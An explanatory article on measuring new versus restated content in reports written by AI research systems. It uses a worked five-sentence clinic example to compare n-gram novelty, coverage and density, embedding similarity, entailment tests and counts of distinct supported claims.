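# Measuring new content versus rearranged material in generated documents

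## What counts as new content, and what it is compared with

Measuring new content means estimating how much of a generated document goes beyond its sources, and how much repeats them or the document's own earlier passages. Several companies offer research systems that produce such documents. A user types a question, and the system searches the web, opens pages, and writes a long report with headings and citations. It does this with a language model, a computer program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. The measurement methods come partly from information retrieval, where researchers built programs to pick out news a reader had not yet seen, and partly from studies of how students write from sources.

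A report can read smoothly, follow a clear outline and cite real pages while adding nothing to its sources. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, describes a historical report whose citations are all genuine and whose structure meets every requirement, but whose main causal judgment repeats one work of secondary scholarship. Every sentence in the report could be true, but it does not return to the counterevidence in the primary materials or explain why the earlier scholar's generalisation fits the present question. This is a thought experiment, so it does not show how often such reports occur.

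*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for research systems, describes two complementary checks in current evaluation: whether evidence supports a report's claims, and whether the report omits relevant information. A report that copied its sources accurately and at length would do well on both.

Scores from current systems partly fit the worry. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) compares four systems on DeepResearch Bench II, a set of 132 research tasks with checklists drawn from expert articles. All four scored higher on presentation (81 to 87 out of 100) than on recall of required facts (42 to 46) or analysis (51 to 61). However, the developers of one of the systems ran the comparison, a language model did the grading, and presentation items may be easier to pass.

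Some evaluators have started to score content separately from polish. Under the grading guide in *CogGen* (2026), a long report with only surface-level facts does not count as deep. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores redundancy separately from quality and treats insight as more than compiling information. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), Zhang, Zhu, Ren and colleagues sorted the failures of research systems into fourteen categories. Fabricated content made up 18.95% of the failures, lack of analytical depth 11.09% and "redundant content piling" 2.51%. The low figure for redundancy counts diagnoses rather than the amount of repeated text, and one diagnosis might cover two lines or ten pages. Their more useful finding is that concise but false reports fail in a different way from verbose and disorganised ones, which is a good reason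 to score invention and repetition separately.

### The kinds of text, in a five-sentence report

Suppose a model receives two short sources about the same clinic:

- Source A: "The clinic cut average waiting time from 40 to 30 minutes in 2024."
- Source B: "Patient visits rose from 200 to 260 a week in 2024."

It then produces this report:

- S1: "Average waiting time at the clinic fell from 40 to 30 minutes in 2024."
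- S2: "Patient visits rose from 200 to 260 a week in 2024."
- S3: "In 2024 the waits at the clinic became ten minutes shorter."
- S4: "Waits fell by 25% while visits rose by 30%, so lower demand cannot explain the shorter waits."
- S5: "New booking software at the clinic caused the improvement."

S1 is a slightly reworded paraphrase of Source A, S2 is a verbatim copy of Source B, and S3 is a repetition of S1. All three are restatement, which means text that repeats, in the same or other words, what one source or an earlier passage already contains. S4 is a synthesis, a supported claim that follows from two or more sources together but from none of them alone. S5 is an unsupported claim because neither source mentions software. It may well be true, as the label describes only its relation to the sources.

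A sixth kind of text, scaffold, has no content of its own. It consists of headings, transitions such as "turning now to demand", and identifiers such as section numbers or the labels S1 to S5 above.

Entailment helps make these definitions precise enough to apply. Text X entails text Y if Y must be true whenever X is true. Judging whether one text entails another is called natural language inference in language-processing research, and *NovAScore* (2024), which proposes a measure of novelty for whole documents, describes it as a widely recognised way to compare the information in two texts. Entailment has a direction. S1 entails S3, because a fall from 40 to 30 minutes is a fall of ten minutes, but S3 does not entail S1, because a fall from 60 to 50 would also fit S3. S3 is therefore pure repetition when it follows S1, but if the order were reversed, S1 would add the starting and finishing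 levels.

The other concept is the atomic claim, a short, self-contained statement that a person or program can check separately. S4 contains three: waits fell by 25%, visits rose by 30%, and lower demand cannot explain the shorter waits. Only the third claim requires both sources.

With entailment as the test, the five sentences sort as follows.

| Sentence | Does one earlier sentence entail it? | Does one source entail it? | Do the sources together entail it? | Kind |
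|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | No | Yes (A) | Yes | Paraphrase |
| S2 | No | Yes (B) | Yes | Verbatim copy |
| S3 | Yes (S1) | Yes (A) | Yes | Repetition |
| S4 | No | No | Yes | Synthesis |
| S5 | No | No | No | Unsupported claim |

The word "one" in the column headings matters because S1 and S2 together entail S4, just as the two sources do. A test that pooled all the earlier sentences would therefore mark the only synthesis in the report as repetition. Pooling the sources would likewise group S4 with the paraphrases. Testing only against each source separately cannot distinguish S4 from S5, so an evaluator needs both the separate test and the pooled one.

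Some cases are still hard to classify. "Waits fell by 25%" appears in neither source, but it follows from Source A by arithmetic, so it counts as restatement under the entailment test. A reader who wanted the percentage might disagree. The conclusion of S4 is also difficult because the classification above assumes that visits are a fair measure of demand, which neither source states. A strict checker would call the conclusion unsupported, since a clinic working through a backlog could see more patients while fewer people sought appointments.

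In *Deep Research*, a survey of research systems, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between deductive novelty (conclusions that follow logically from known facts) and generative novelty (new combinations or perspectives). S4 is an example of deductive novelty. They also warn that output that looks original may contain invented connections and unverifiable claims, which applies to S5. A measure that rewarded novelty alone would give S4 and S5 equal credit.

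### Three baselines for "new"

Whether a sentence is new depends on what it is compared with. Content is new to the document if no earlier passage contains it. It is new compared with the sources if no source in the chosen set contains it. It is new to the world if nobody has put it forward before. S1 is new to the document but not new compared with the sources. S4 is new in both respects but may not be new to the world. The clinic's manager may have made the same point at a staff meeting, and comparing S4 with Sources A and B could not reveal that.

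DeepResearch Bench II shows that content can be new against one of these baselines but not another. Its checklists come from articles that experts have already published, and its rules bar systems from relying on those articles. A system that passes an analysis item may therefore have reached a conclusion that none of its sources contained, but the conclusion is not new to the world because it matches one already published.

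Comparing content with a fixed set of texts can establish whether it is new to the document or new compared with the sources. *Novelty Detection* (Soboroff and Harman, 2005) describes retrieval trials that accepted the same restriction. They ran from 2002 to 2004 at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each system received a topic and an ordered set of documents, split into sentences, and had to return the sentences that were both relevant and new. "New" meant absent from the earlier documents in that set. The organisers deliberately ignored what the reader might already know from elsewhere.

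Showing that content is new to the world requires other evidence. Shi and colleagues discuss one proposal to give a system only documents from before a certain date, then check whether later publications confirm its conclusions. This could work for a scientific hypothesis, but it would reveal little about most sentences in an ordinary report, and it means waiting for the later publications.

### Choices to make before measuring

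An evaluator first has to choose the source set, the texts to compare the document with. It might include only the texts the document cites, every page the system retrieved, or everything the model received. Suppose the five-sentence report cites only Source A, and the evaluator compares it only with cited texts. S2, a word-for-word copy of Source B, now counts as unsupported, and so does S4. The number of unsupported sentences rises from one to three, although the report has not changed.

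The source set may need to include the system's plan as well as the pages it retrieved. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* traces one example in which the system planned a review of portfolio management before writing any sections. A critic step flagged that the plan lacked "Deep Portfolio Theory", a revision step added the topic with its own research question, and the finished report contained a passage on it. An evaluator who compared the report only with web pages might credit the writing step with an idea that came from the plan.

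For measuring restatement, the safest default is to compare the document with the widest set of sources the evaluator can recover, because text copied from a missing source looks new. Cited texts are suited to checking whether a reader can trace a claim. Neither set includes the model's training data, which an outside evaluator usually cannot list, so a true statement reproduced from training will count as unsupported if no text in the set supports it.

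The unit of comparison matters nearly as much. Word-level comparison finds copying but is less reliable for S3, which shares few words with Source A. Soboroff and Harman report that assessing novelty by whole document is rarely useful because nearly every document, especially in news, contains something new. The TREC trials therefore used sentences. In the clinic report, two of the five sentences (S4 and S5) are new compared with the sources. If the evaluator splits S4 into its three atomic claims and counts each other sentence as one claim, two of the seven claims are new. If the evaluator treats the report as a single paragraph, all of it counts as new.

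People find these judgments hard. In the 2004 trials, a second assessor chose a median of 60% of the sentences that the topic's author had marked as relevant, and 35% of those that the author had marked as new. Part of the drop occurred because a sentence had to be judged relevant before it could count as new. Filtering can also change the share of sentences counted as new. In the 2002 pilot, assessors kept a median of only 2% of sentences as relevant and called 93% of those new, whereas in 2004 they kept 20% and called 40% of them new. Soboroff and Harman attribute the pilot's figures to disagreement about relevance and to confusing instructions, and they set its data aside. The contrast is still a warning that filtering a document before measuring it can raise the share counted as new, because a small amount of text leaves little room for repetition.

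An evaluator also has to decide what to leave out. Quotations and bibliographies repeat text from other sources by design, and an executive summary is meant to repeat the body, so counting them as restatement would penalise a document for following convention. Scaffold also needs a rule, because some evaluations award points for it. Under the general rubric in *Dr. Bench* (2025), a report earns two points for having an introduction, body and conclusion, two for summarising its findings in the conclusion and one for smooth transitions. The rubric also has items on substance, such as coverage of the key aspects of the topic, but a report can earn the points for structure without any substance. Some headings make claims, as "Demand cannot explain the shorter waits" would, and an evaluator who removed every heading would lose them.

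Sometimes a document should only restate its sources. A summary of a public inquiry should add nothing to the inquiry's report, so a sentence like S4 would not belong there, even if it were sound. Shi and colleagues divide research systems into three phases with different expectations. Agentic search finds sources and extracts short answers that stay faithful to them. Integrated research combines varied evidence into a report and deals with conflicts between sources. The "full-stack AI scientist" proposes and tests new hypotheses. A low share of new content is desirable in agentic search but suggests a problem in integrated research. Some repetition within a report is also legitimate, since separately written sections may need the same evidence.

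### Knowledge telling and knowledge transforming

Long before language models could write reports, the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia drew a similar distinction between two models of composition. In knowledge telling, a writer uses cues from the assignment, the genre and the text so far to search memory, and writes down whatever seems appropriate. In knowledge transforming, the writer moves between problems of content (what is true, what is consistent) and problems of rhetoric (what will persuade), and solving one can require changing the other. For instance, a writer who looks for an example to strengthen an argument may end up changing their mind.

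Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia (1988), in *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition*, tested the models on 36 schoolchildren and six adults. The participants planned an essay aloud on whether children should choose the subjects they study, and raters graded the main point of each plan. A bare yes or no was graded level 1, and a distinct idea, such as that the degree of choice should increase with age, was graded level 3. Writers at level 1 reached their main point in a median of about 15 seconds, and writers at the higher levels in about six and a half minutes. The researchers also looked for six kinds of deliberate planning, such as checking whether the ideas fit together. Writers at level 1 used an average of 0.17 of the six and writers at level 3 used 4.75, although only four people reached level 3.

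Knowledge telling still produces orderly text as a by-product, because memory is already partly organised and a familiar genre adds more structure. In a second study, fifth-graders could not reliably tell an accurate statement of their own main point from a distorted one, yet the experimenters always found a main point in the students' essays. Good organisation in a finished text is therefore weak evidence that anyone worked on its content.

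Bereiter and colleagues insist that these are idealised models, not types of people. The models also describe a mental process, whereas someone evaluating a generated document usually has only the text. The terms can safely be applied to generated text if they describe only how sentences relate to sources, not what happened inside the language model. Researchers have also used the terms to study how people write with AI. *Evidence-centered Assessment for Writing with Generative AI* (2024) classifies accepting the model's suggestions unchanged as telling and reworking them as transforming, but acknowledges that some behaviour fits neither category.

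Rakovic (2019) applied the distinction between knowledge telling and knowledge transforming to individual sentences, in a doctoral thesis on 38 undergraduate essays written from several sources. Two thirds of the sentences that offered evidence were knowledge telling, mostly copy or paraphrase. Marttunen and Kiili (2022) similarly found that university students could identify relevant reasons in their sources but seldom connected arguments across texts. Rakovic also scored each essay for knowledge transforming, and the scores correlated only weakly with the instructor's marks, perhaps because students could meet the assignment's requirements by telling alone or because the instructor rewarded other qualities.

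Rakovic trained a program to make the classification automatically. *Automatic identification of knowledge‐transforming content in argument essays developed from multiple sources* (Raković, Winne and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program labelled nearly three in four sentences correctly. If the test sentences had the same mix of labels as the essays, labelling every sentence "telling" would have been right about two times in three, so the program was only a modest improvement. Two of the eight features that proved important in the thesis compare a sentence directly with its source, by how many content words they share and how close they are in meaning.

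## Comparing the document with its sources: shared wording and shared meaning

Raković's program compared a student's sentence with its source by the content words they shared and by how close they were in meaning. Nearly every measure of restatement uses one of these two methods. Counting shared words is quick, and a reader can check the result by eye, but it misses good paraphrases. Comparing meaning catches more paraphrases, but a program can only estimate meaning, and its estimates are often poor on negation and numbers, which a factual report almost always needs.

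### Novel n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Patient visits rose" is a 3-gram, and the eleven words of S2 contain nine 3-grams. To find the percentage of novel n-grams, a program lists every n-gram in the document, looks each one up in the sources, and reports the percentage that do not appear there.

Some evaluators instead report the share of n-word sequences that do appear in the sources. *EvidenT* (2026), which presents an assistant that answers questions from company documents, uses this share with n = 10 as its stricter setting, since ten words in a row seldom match by accident. The assistant scored close to the maximum, as intended, because its filtering step keeps text that is almost entirely verbatim. The same score would be a bad sign in a report meant to provide analysis.

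The percentage of novel n-grams depends heavily on n. *Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019) examined summaries that professional editors had written from two to ten news articles each. About 18% of the single words in the summaries were absent from the articles, along with 57% of the 2-grams, 76% of the 3-grams and 82% of the 4-grams. A percentage of novel n-grams therefore means little unless the evaluator also gives n. Longer n-grams are also more sensitive to small edits, because changing one word in the middle of a copied sentence makes up to n of its n-grams novel.

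In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) used the measure to compare short summaries that researchers had written for annotated bibliographies with summaries by five openly downloadable language models. The models summarised 35,621 research abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine. On average, 46% of the words in the researchers' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. For 3-grams, the figures were 95% for the researchers and 88% to 93% for the models. The models stayed closer to the abstract's wording, but the researchers had presumably read the whole paper, so some of their "new" words may come from parts that the abstract leaves out. The clinic example had the same problem when the evaluator compared the report only with Source A.

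New wording does not necessarily mean new thinking, either. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) collected 8,618 annotations from expert writers who closely read human and machine text. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative. This figure does not apply directly to reports, because creativity is a stricter test than adding a claim.

### Coverage and density

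The percentage of novel n-grams does not distinguish well between a document that borrows scattered words and one that lifts whole passages. Two measures from 2018 summarisation research were designed to make this distinction. For *NEWSROOM*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) collected 1.3 million news articles with summaries from 38 publications, and wanted to describe how different newsrooms mix copying with rewriting.

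The method starts with a greedy search, which takes the longest match available at each step and never revisits an earlier choice. The program begins at the first word of the document and finds every place where that word occurs in the source. From each place, it reads forward in both texts for as long as the words agree. It marks the longest run as a shared fragment and moves to the first word after it in the document. If the starting word does not occur in the source, the program marks it as new and moves on by one word.

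With |S| for the number of words in the document and |f| for the number of words in a shared fragment, the two measures are:

Coverage = (1/|S|) Σ|f|

Density = (1/|S|) Σ|f|²

Coverage is the share of the document's words that lie in shared fragments. Density is the average length of the fragment to which each word belongs, with unshared words counting as zero. To calculate density, square the length of each fragment, add the squares, and divide by the number of words in the document. The lengths are squared because each word in a four-word fragment counts as four, so the fragment contributes 16. Grusky and colleagues give the example of a ten-word summary with one shared fragment of three words and another of four. Its coverage is 7/10 and its density is (9 + 16)/10, or 2.5. If the same seven words had matched one at a time, coverage would still be 0.7 but density would fall to 0.7.

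Grusky and colleagues point out that a writer can rearrange a source's words to express an idea the source does not contain. This may have happened in a text with high coverage and low density, but high density mostly rules it out, at least for the passages that match.

### The clinic report, measured by its wording

Applying these measures to the five-sentence report requires a few choices. For the figures below, all text is in lower case without punctuation, and "30%" counts as one word. Sources A and B are searched separately, and the longer match is kept. A single shared word counts as a fragment.

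| Sentence | Kind | Novel words | Novel 3-grams | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Paraphrase | 2/14 (14%) | 6/12 (50%) | 12/14 (0.86) | 62/14 (4.43) |
| S2 | Verbatim copy | 0/11 (0%) | 0/9 (0%) | 11/11 (1.00) | 121/11 (11.00) |
| S3 | Repetition | 5/11 (45%) | 9/9 (100%) | 6/11 (0.55) | 10/11 (0.91) |
| S4 | Synthesis | 14/17 (82%) | 15/15 (100%) | 3/17 (0.18) | 5/17 (0.29) |
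| S5 | Unsupported claim | 6/9 (67%) | 7/7 (100%) | 3/9 (0.33) | 5/9 (0.56) |

In S1, the search finds "average waiting time" (three words), "the clinic" (two) and "from 40 to 30 minutes in 2024" (seven). Only "at" and "fell" are new. The squares of these lengths are 9, 4 and 49, which add up to 62.

S2 stands out because its density of 11 equals the length of the whole sentence, so the program has found the copy. S1 also looks derivative, which is correct.

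The measures work poorly on the other three sentences. S3 adds nothing to S1 and Source A, yet it comes out as fairly original because barely half its words match and its density is below 1. This is partly because the search covers only the sources (finding repetition inside a document needs a separate search), and partly because "waits" and "ten minutes shorter" are new wording for an old fact. S4 and S5 share almost nothing with the sources beyond "the", "the clinic" and "visits rose". The invention has slightly higher coverage than the synthesis because of the word "clinic", so the difference doesn't show which sentence the sources support. With 3-grams, the repetition, the synthesis and the invention all score 100% novel.

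As the table shows, coverage always equals one minus the share of novel single words. Any word that occurs in the source belongs to a fragment of at least one word, so the greedy search affects only density. An evaluator who wants coverage to add information beyond that share can require fragments of at least two words. Coverage then falls to 4/11 for S3, 2/17 for S4 and 2/9 for S5. This removes some accidental matches, but the invention still scores higher than the synthesis.

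Word matching also fails to detect reversals. Suppose the report had included the false sentence "Average waiting time at the clinic rose from 30 to 40 minutes in 2024." Every word except "at" appears in one of the sources, including "rose from", which is in Source B. Coverage is therefore 13/14, higher than for the accurate paraphrase in S1. Density drops to 29/14, but a careful paraphrase can score that low too, so the drop would not reveal the error.

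The way an evaluator combines several sources can also change the figures. Fabbri and colleagues adapted coverage and density to several sources by joining the sources end to end and treating them as one text, which can create matches across the join. S1 ends with the last seven words of Source A, and S2 is the whole of Source B. If the evaluator joins A to B and searches the whole report at once, it finds a single shared run of 18 words, although neither source contains that passage. Density rises from 203/62 (3.3) to 357/62 (5.8), and coverage stays at 35/62.

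None of these measures shows whether copying is a fault, and *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) found that summaries with higher density tend to get better marks for factual consistency.

### Thirty characters and 320 reports

*Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured shared wording in characters instead of words. Forty pairs of students researched four topics, such as air pollution and childhood autism, using a different search tool for each. Each student then wrote a report alone on each topic, which gave 320 reports. A report's "independence" was the percentage of its 30-character sequences that did not appear in another pair's report on the same topic. A model judge (a language model used as a grader) scored each report from 1 to 7 for richness, meaning sufficient relevant and specific information.

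| Search tool | Richness | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 4.56 | 60.77% |
| Plug-in that lists web results in the chat | 4.48 | 58.57% |
| Language model answering from memory | 4.21 | 99.45% |
| Language model that searches the web and cites pages | 4.24 | 83.84% |

The tools that led to richer reports also led to more reuse of wording. Gong and colleagues explain that students who browsed web pages found more detail and copied more of it. They attribute part of the gap in richness to a limit on the length of the language models' chat replies, which left less to copy. The pattern therefore does not show that copying makes a report richer. The differences in richness are also small, about a third of a point.

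Independence measures restatement only indirectly, because it compares reports with each other and not with the pages the students read. Two pairs who copied the same web page will match, but a student who copied a page nobody else found will look fully independent. So will a student who pasted in a language model's answer, if the model worded its answers differently for other pairs. Such copying could account for some of the 99.45%, and Gong and colleagues caution that a high value does not prove originality. The measure is most useful when the sources are missing but many documents on the same question are available.

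This measure is also much stricter than coverage. If we apply it to S1 and Source A instead of to pairs of reports, only one of S1's 40 sequences of 30 characters occurs in the source, so S1 counts as 97.5% "independent", even though 12 of its 14 words are shared with the source by coverage. Thirty characters is five or six words in English but can be a whole sentence in Chinese, so a cut-off chosen for one language does not suit another.

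### Comparing meaning with embeddings

To recognise S3 as restatement, a program must detect that "waits became ten minutes shorter" and "cut average waiting time from 40 to 30 minutes" are about the same fact. The usual tool is an embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects have similar lists.

The simplest embedding is a count of words. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) discusses the sentences "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". Over the words *the*, *horse*, *is*, *white* and *not*, their counts are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For these sentences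 it is 4/(2 × √5), or 0.89, on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same direction). "That stallion has a pale coat" scores 0 against "The horse is white", although it means much the same.

Modern embedding models deal with the stallion. They learn from very large amounts of text which words turn up in similar surroundings, and they turn each sentence into several hundred or several thousand numbers that reflect this. To measure restatement with one, an evaluator works through five steps:

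1. Split the document and every source into sentences, replacing words such as "it" with what they refer to where possible.
2. Run each sentence through the embedding model once.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each document sentence and each source sentence.
4. For each document sentence, keep the highest value and the source sentence that produced it, so that a person can read the two side by side.
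5. Set a threshold using pairs of sentences that people have labelled as having the same content or not, and count every document sentence above the threshold as restatement.

The result is the share of the document's sentences whose best match in the sources exceeds the threshold.

Comparing embeddings can detect paraphrase far better than matching words. PAN, a long-running series of competitions on text analysis, tested this in 2025 on scientific papers in which a language model had replaced some paragraphs with paraphrased paragraphs from another paper. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe et al., 2025) describes a baseline that applies the method to paragraphs instead of sentences. With its best embedding model, the baseline found 82% of the reused text, while a 2012 program that looks for overlapping n-grams found 8%. For both, just under 60%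 of the flagged text was actually reused, and the rest was false alarms.

The organisers also ran the programs on PAN's 2012 data, and the overall ranking reversed. The n-gram program had a combined score of 0.50 against 0.39 for the embeddings, and 99% of what it flagged was correct. The ranking reversed partly because the embedding baseline compared whole paragraphs, which did not suit the older data. An evaluator should not assume that a threshold and a unit of text that worked on one collection will work on the next.

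Replacing whole paragraphs also made the test easy, as the organisers acknowledged in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026). For the next competition they had language models merge two to four papers into a new one, and asked teams to find the originals among 100,000 articles. Merging papers is closer to what a research system does. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings with BM25, a long-established formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 found 58% of the true sources in its first ten results, and embeddings found 45%. The winning team combined the two and reached 85%. It searched with one sentence at a time, which worked better than using longer passages or the whole paper.

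Word matching did well here because paraphrasing tends to leave technical terms unchanged, especially in physics and computer science, where most of the test papers came from. The organisers had also discarded generated papers whose sources were hard to trace. On a second, largely unfiltered set, BM25's lead nearly disappeared (55% against 53%). The competition also tested only whether systems could identify a text's source papers, not whether they could find the sentences that repeat them. In practice, an evaluator can use rare words to find the likely sources and embeddings to find the reworded sentences within them.

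Comparisons of wording and of meaning can both miss borrowed ideas. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the origins of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it, without acknowledgement. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for catching ideas that the researchers had deliberately made a model plagiarise. The experts' task differed from that of a program with a fixed source set, because they could draw on everything they knew about their field.

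### Negation and changed numbers

Embedding models learn from the contexts in which text appears, and a statement and its denial appear in similar contexts. People write "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" in the same kinds of article, next to the same words. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses this to explain why sentences that differ only by a "not" have a high cosine similarity.

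Negating a sentence can change its similarity score less than a harmless rewording does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence about a grant programme and changes "may be available" to "may very well be available", which hardly alters the meaning. The similarity between the two versions is 0.96, while the similarity between one of them and its negation is 0.98. This is a single example with one embedding model, but no similarity threshold could accept the harmless change here and reject the negation.

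Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The software raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96. The lowest score was 0.83 among the 56 rewrites and 0.87 among 15 faithful ones, and the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely. The scores were more misleading for changed quantities and for weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", than for negation.

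Frias traces this to the way people edit. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes one word, while restating it faithfully can mean replacing most of its words. In his material, reversed sentences shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%. A score that tracks wording will therefore tend to rank the reversal as the closer match. Some embedding models did much better when he compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap. The two strongest scored the paraphrase higher in roughly 80% to 90% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The choice of model therefore matters, but reversals and paraphrases in ordinary documents do not have equalised overlap.

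His test sets are small, with ten pairs for each condition, and a language model generated them under one person's direction. Other evidence also supports the finding about negation, though. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that training embedding models on examples of negation and hedging clearly improved their results on negation tests.

Numbers are at least as hard for embedding models. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer might give Alice a 20% stake and the other 5%. A model passed if the correct answer had the higher similarity to the question. Thirteen models averaged 54% across various number formats, while guessing would give 50%. The best single result was 74%, on decimals such as 0.8. On four-digit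 whole numbers, the average was no better than chance.

The task is harder than matching two statements, since it requires recognizing that 20 exceeds 15, but it is still close to what checking a report requires. If a source gives growth in market share as 2% and the report gives it as 20%, the comparison should show a mismatch, and these results give little reason to expect that it will. Extracting the numbers from both sentences and comparing them exactly is a simple safeguard. It would catch 2% against 20%, but not the false sentence about waits rising from 30 to 40 minutes, which has the right numbers in the wrong order.

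### Why synthesis can look like restatement

This tendency to follow topic more than content also causes a less obvious error. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* observes that the standard definition of semantic similarity in this field depends mainly on topic. Every sentence in a focused report is on topic. Both sources and most of the report mention the clinic, its waits, its visits and the year 2024, so S4 is probably fairly similar to both sources, even though its conclusion appears in neither. S5 mentions the clinic and an improvement, so its similarity may be almost as high.

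The evaluator then has no good threshold to choose. S3 restates a source in new words, so catching it requires a low threshold, which may also flag S4. A higher threshold avoids flagging S4 but counts S3 as new. On this measure, a report that draws careful conclusions from its sources can score as more derivative than one that strays off topic.

Sinha's *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) shows how badly embedding similarity can fail to separate faithful answers from invented ones. He tested plausible false answers written by ChatGPT, combining embedding similarity with two related measures into a score for distance from the source. The invented answers averaged 0.332 and the faithful ones 0.302, with a wide spread in both groups. With embeddings alone, a threshold that caught about 95% of the invented answers also flagged every faithful one. The same method worked perfectly on another set, where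 he had created false answers by swapping in answers to other questions. Those answers were off topic, or nearly so, which embeddings detect well.

If the pairs labelled "different content" in step 5 come from unrelated texts, almost any threshold will look excellent. They need to include sentences on the same topic that make a different claim, such as S4 against Source A, and some reversals and changed numbers. Checking the result requires a second set of pairs, written by other people. Frias tried to repair his gate by using word overlap as well as similarity. He tuned the repair on one set of texts and then tested it, unchanged, on two others. Its accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful rewrites, was 75% on the first of these but only 53% on the second, which a language model had written in a separate session without access to his other texts.

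Copying a threshold from existing software is no safer. Frias found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95 in nine working programs. When he tried five such values with nine embedding set-ups on two tasks, the median accuracy was 52.5% and the best was 70%.

### Entailment has a direction

Cosine similarity is symmetrical, whereas entailment runs from S1 to S3 but not back. That direction matters when measuring what a document adds. Suppose a report contained the sentence "Average waiting time fell from 40 to 30 minutes after the clinic hired two nurses." Its wording and topic are very close to Source A's, so a comparison of embeddings would probably count it as restatement. An entailment test would detect the added claim, because Source A never mentions nurses and so does not make the sentence true. A sentence that only leaves out half of what its source contains is still fully entailed, however much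 the similarity falls.

Entailment also handles reversals of meaning correctly, at least in principle. "Administer the drug" does not follow from "withhold the drug", even though the phrases share two of their three words.

Entailment is the right thing to test for, but the test's advantage depends on the program that judges it, and these programs make mistakes. In Sinha's test, a single entailment model did no better than embeddings and flagged every faithful answer. A combination of two flagged 57% of the faithful answers and caught 93% of the inventions. A small general-purpose language model, used as a judge, flagged only 7% of the faithful answers but caught fewer inventions (67%). Embeddings set to catch the same share of inventions flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. Frias tried an entailment model in place of cosine similarity, and it ranked pairs well on his first set but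 no better than chance on the second.

The score also depends on how the evaluator supplies the sources. Sinha's entailment formula matches each sentence of an answer with the one retrieved document that supports it best, then scores the whole answer by its least supported sentence. If the clinic's two sources are supplied as two documents, S4 therefore lowers the whole report's score.

### The cost of a long source set

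A generated report may draw on hundreds of web pages. Suppose the report has 200 sentences and its sources have 20,000, all averaging about 20 words.

Looking up n-grams takes the least computation. A program stores the sources' n-grams in an index once, then checks each n-gram of the report against it, which takes seconds on a laptop. The greedy search is slower in its plain form, since it may compare each of the report's 4,000 words with each of the 400,000 in the sources. That makes 1.6 billion comparisons, but each is simple, and an index of where each word occurs avoids most of them.

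Comparing a 200-sentence report with 20,000 source sentences by embedding takes 20,200 model runs, one for each sentence. Calculating the four million cosine similarities is then quick, and the evaluator can store the source embeddings and reuse them for the next report. An entailment model usually has to read both sentences together, so it needs a separate run for each of the four million pairs, which takes about 11 hours at 100 pairs a second. A thorough search for synthesis would test each report sentence against every possible pair of source sentences, which would take more than 12 years at the same rate.

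Evaluators therefore tend to combine the methods, using BM25 or embeddings to pick perhaps ten source sentences for each report sentence and testing only those for entailment. The example then needs 2,000 runs, plus another 9,000 if the evaluator also tests every pair of source sentences in each shortlist. Even these shortcuts can be slow on a large collection. In the 2026 PAN competition, one team's best method, which processes its top candidates again together with the query, exceeded the organisers' 48-hour limit, although a close variant finished.

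A shortlist can also leave out a true source. When Greiner-Petter and colleagues extended the 2026 results from the first 10 articles to the first 100, the share of true sources found rose from 45% to 73% for embeddings and from 85% to 96% for the winning team. The entailment test never checks a source that isn't on the shortlist, so text that restates that source will look unsupported.

The size of the source set affects the scores as well as the cost. Adding texts can raise coverage and each sentence's best cosine similarity, but never lower them, because there are more places to find a match. With 400,000 words of sources, nearly every common word in the report will occur somewhere, and coverage approaches 1 for copied and original sentences alike. Size has less effect on density and longer n-grams, since long runs rarely match by chance. For embeddings, the evaluator should set the threshold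 on a source set about as large as the one in use, and should compare two reports only if their source sets are similar in size.

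## Counting distinct claims

Coverage, density and cosine similarity measure how closely a document follows its sources, not how many distinct claims it contains. Someone who complains that a forty-page report "has about two pages in it" means that it contains few distinct claims for its length. An evaluator can estimate the number by splitting the text into atomic claims, removing duplicates and counting the rest. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which claims are duplicates.

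The full procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims. A language model usually does this one sentence at a time.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing "it" with "the clinic".
3. Remove every claim that another claim in the list entails.
4. Discard trivial claims, meaning those that would be true of almost any subject of the same kind, such as "the clinic has patients".
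5. Check each remaining claim against the source set.
6. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of words in the document, and multiply by 100.

The result is the number of distinct supported claims per 100 words, a measure of information density.

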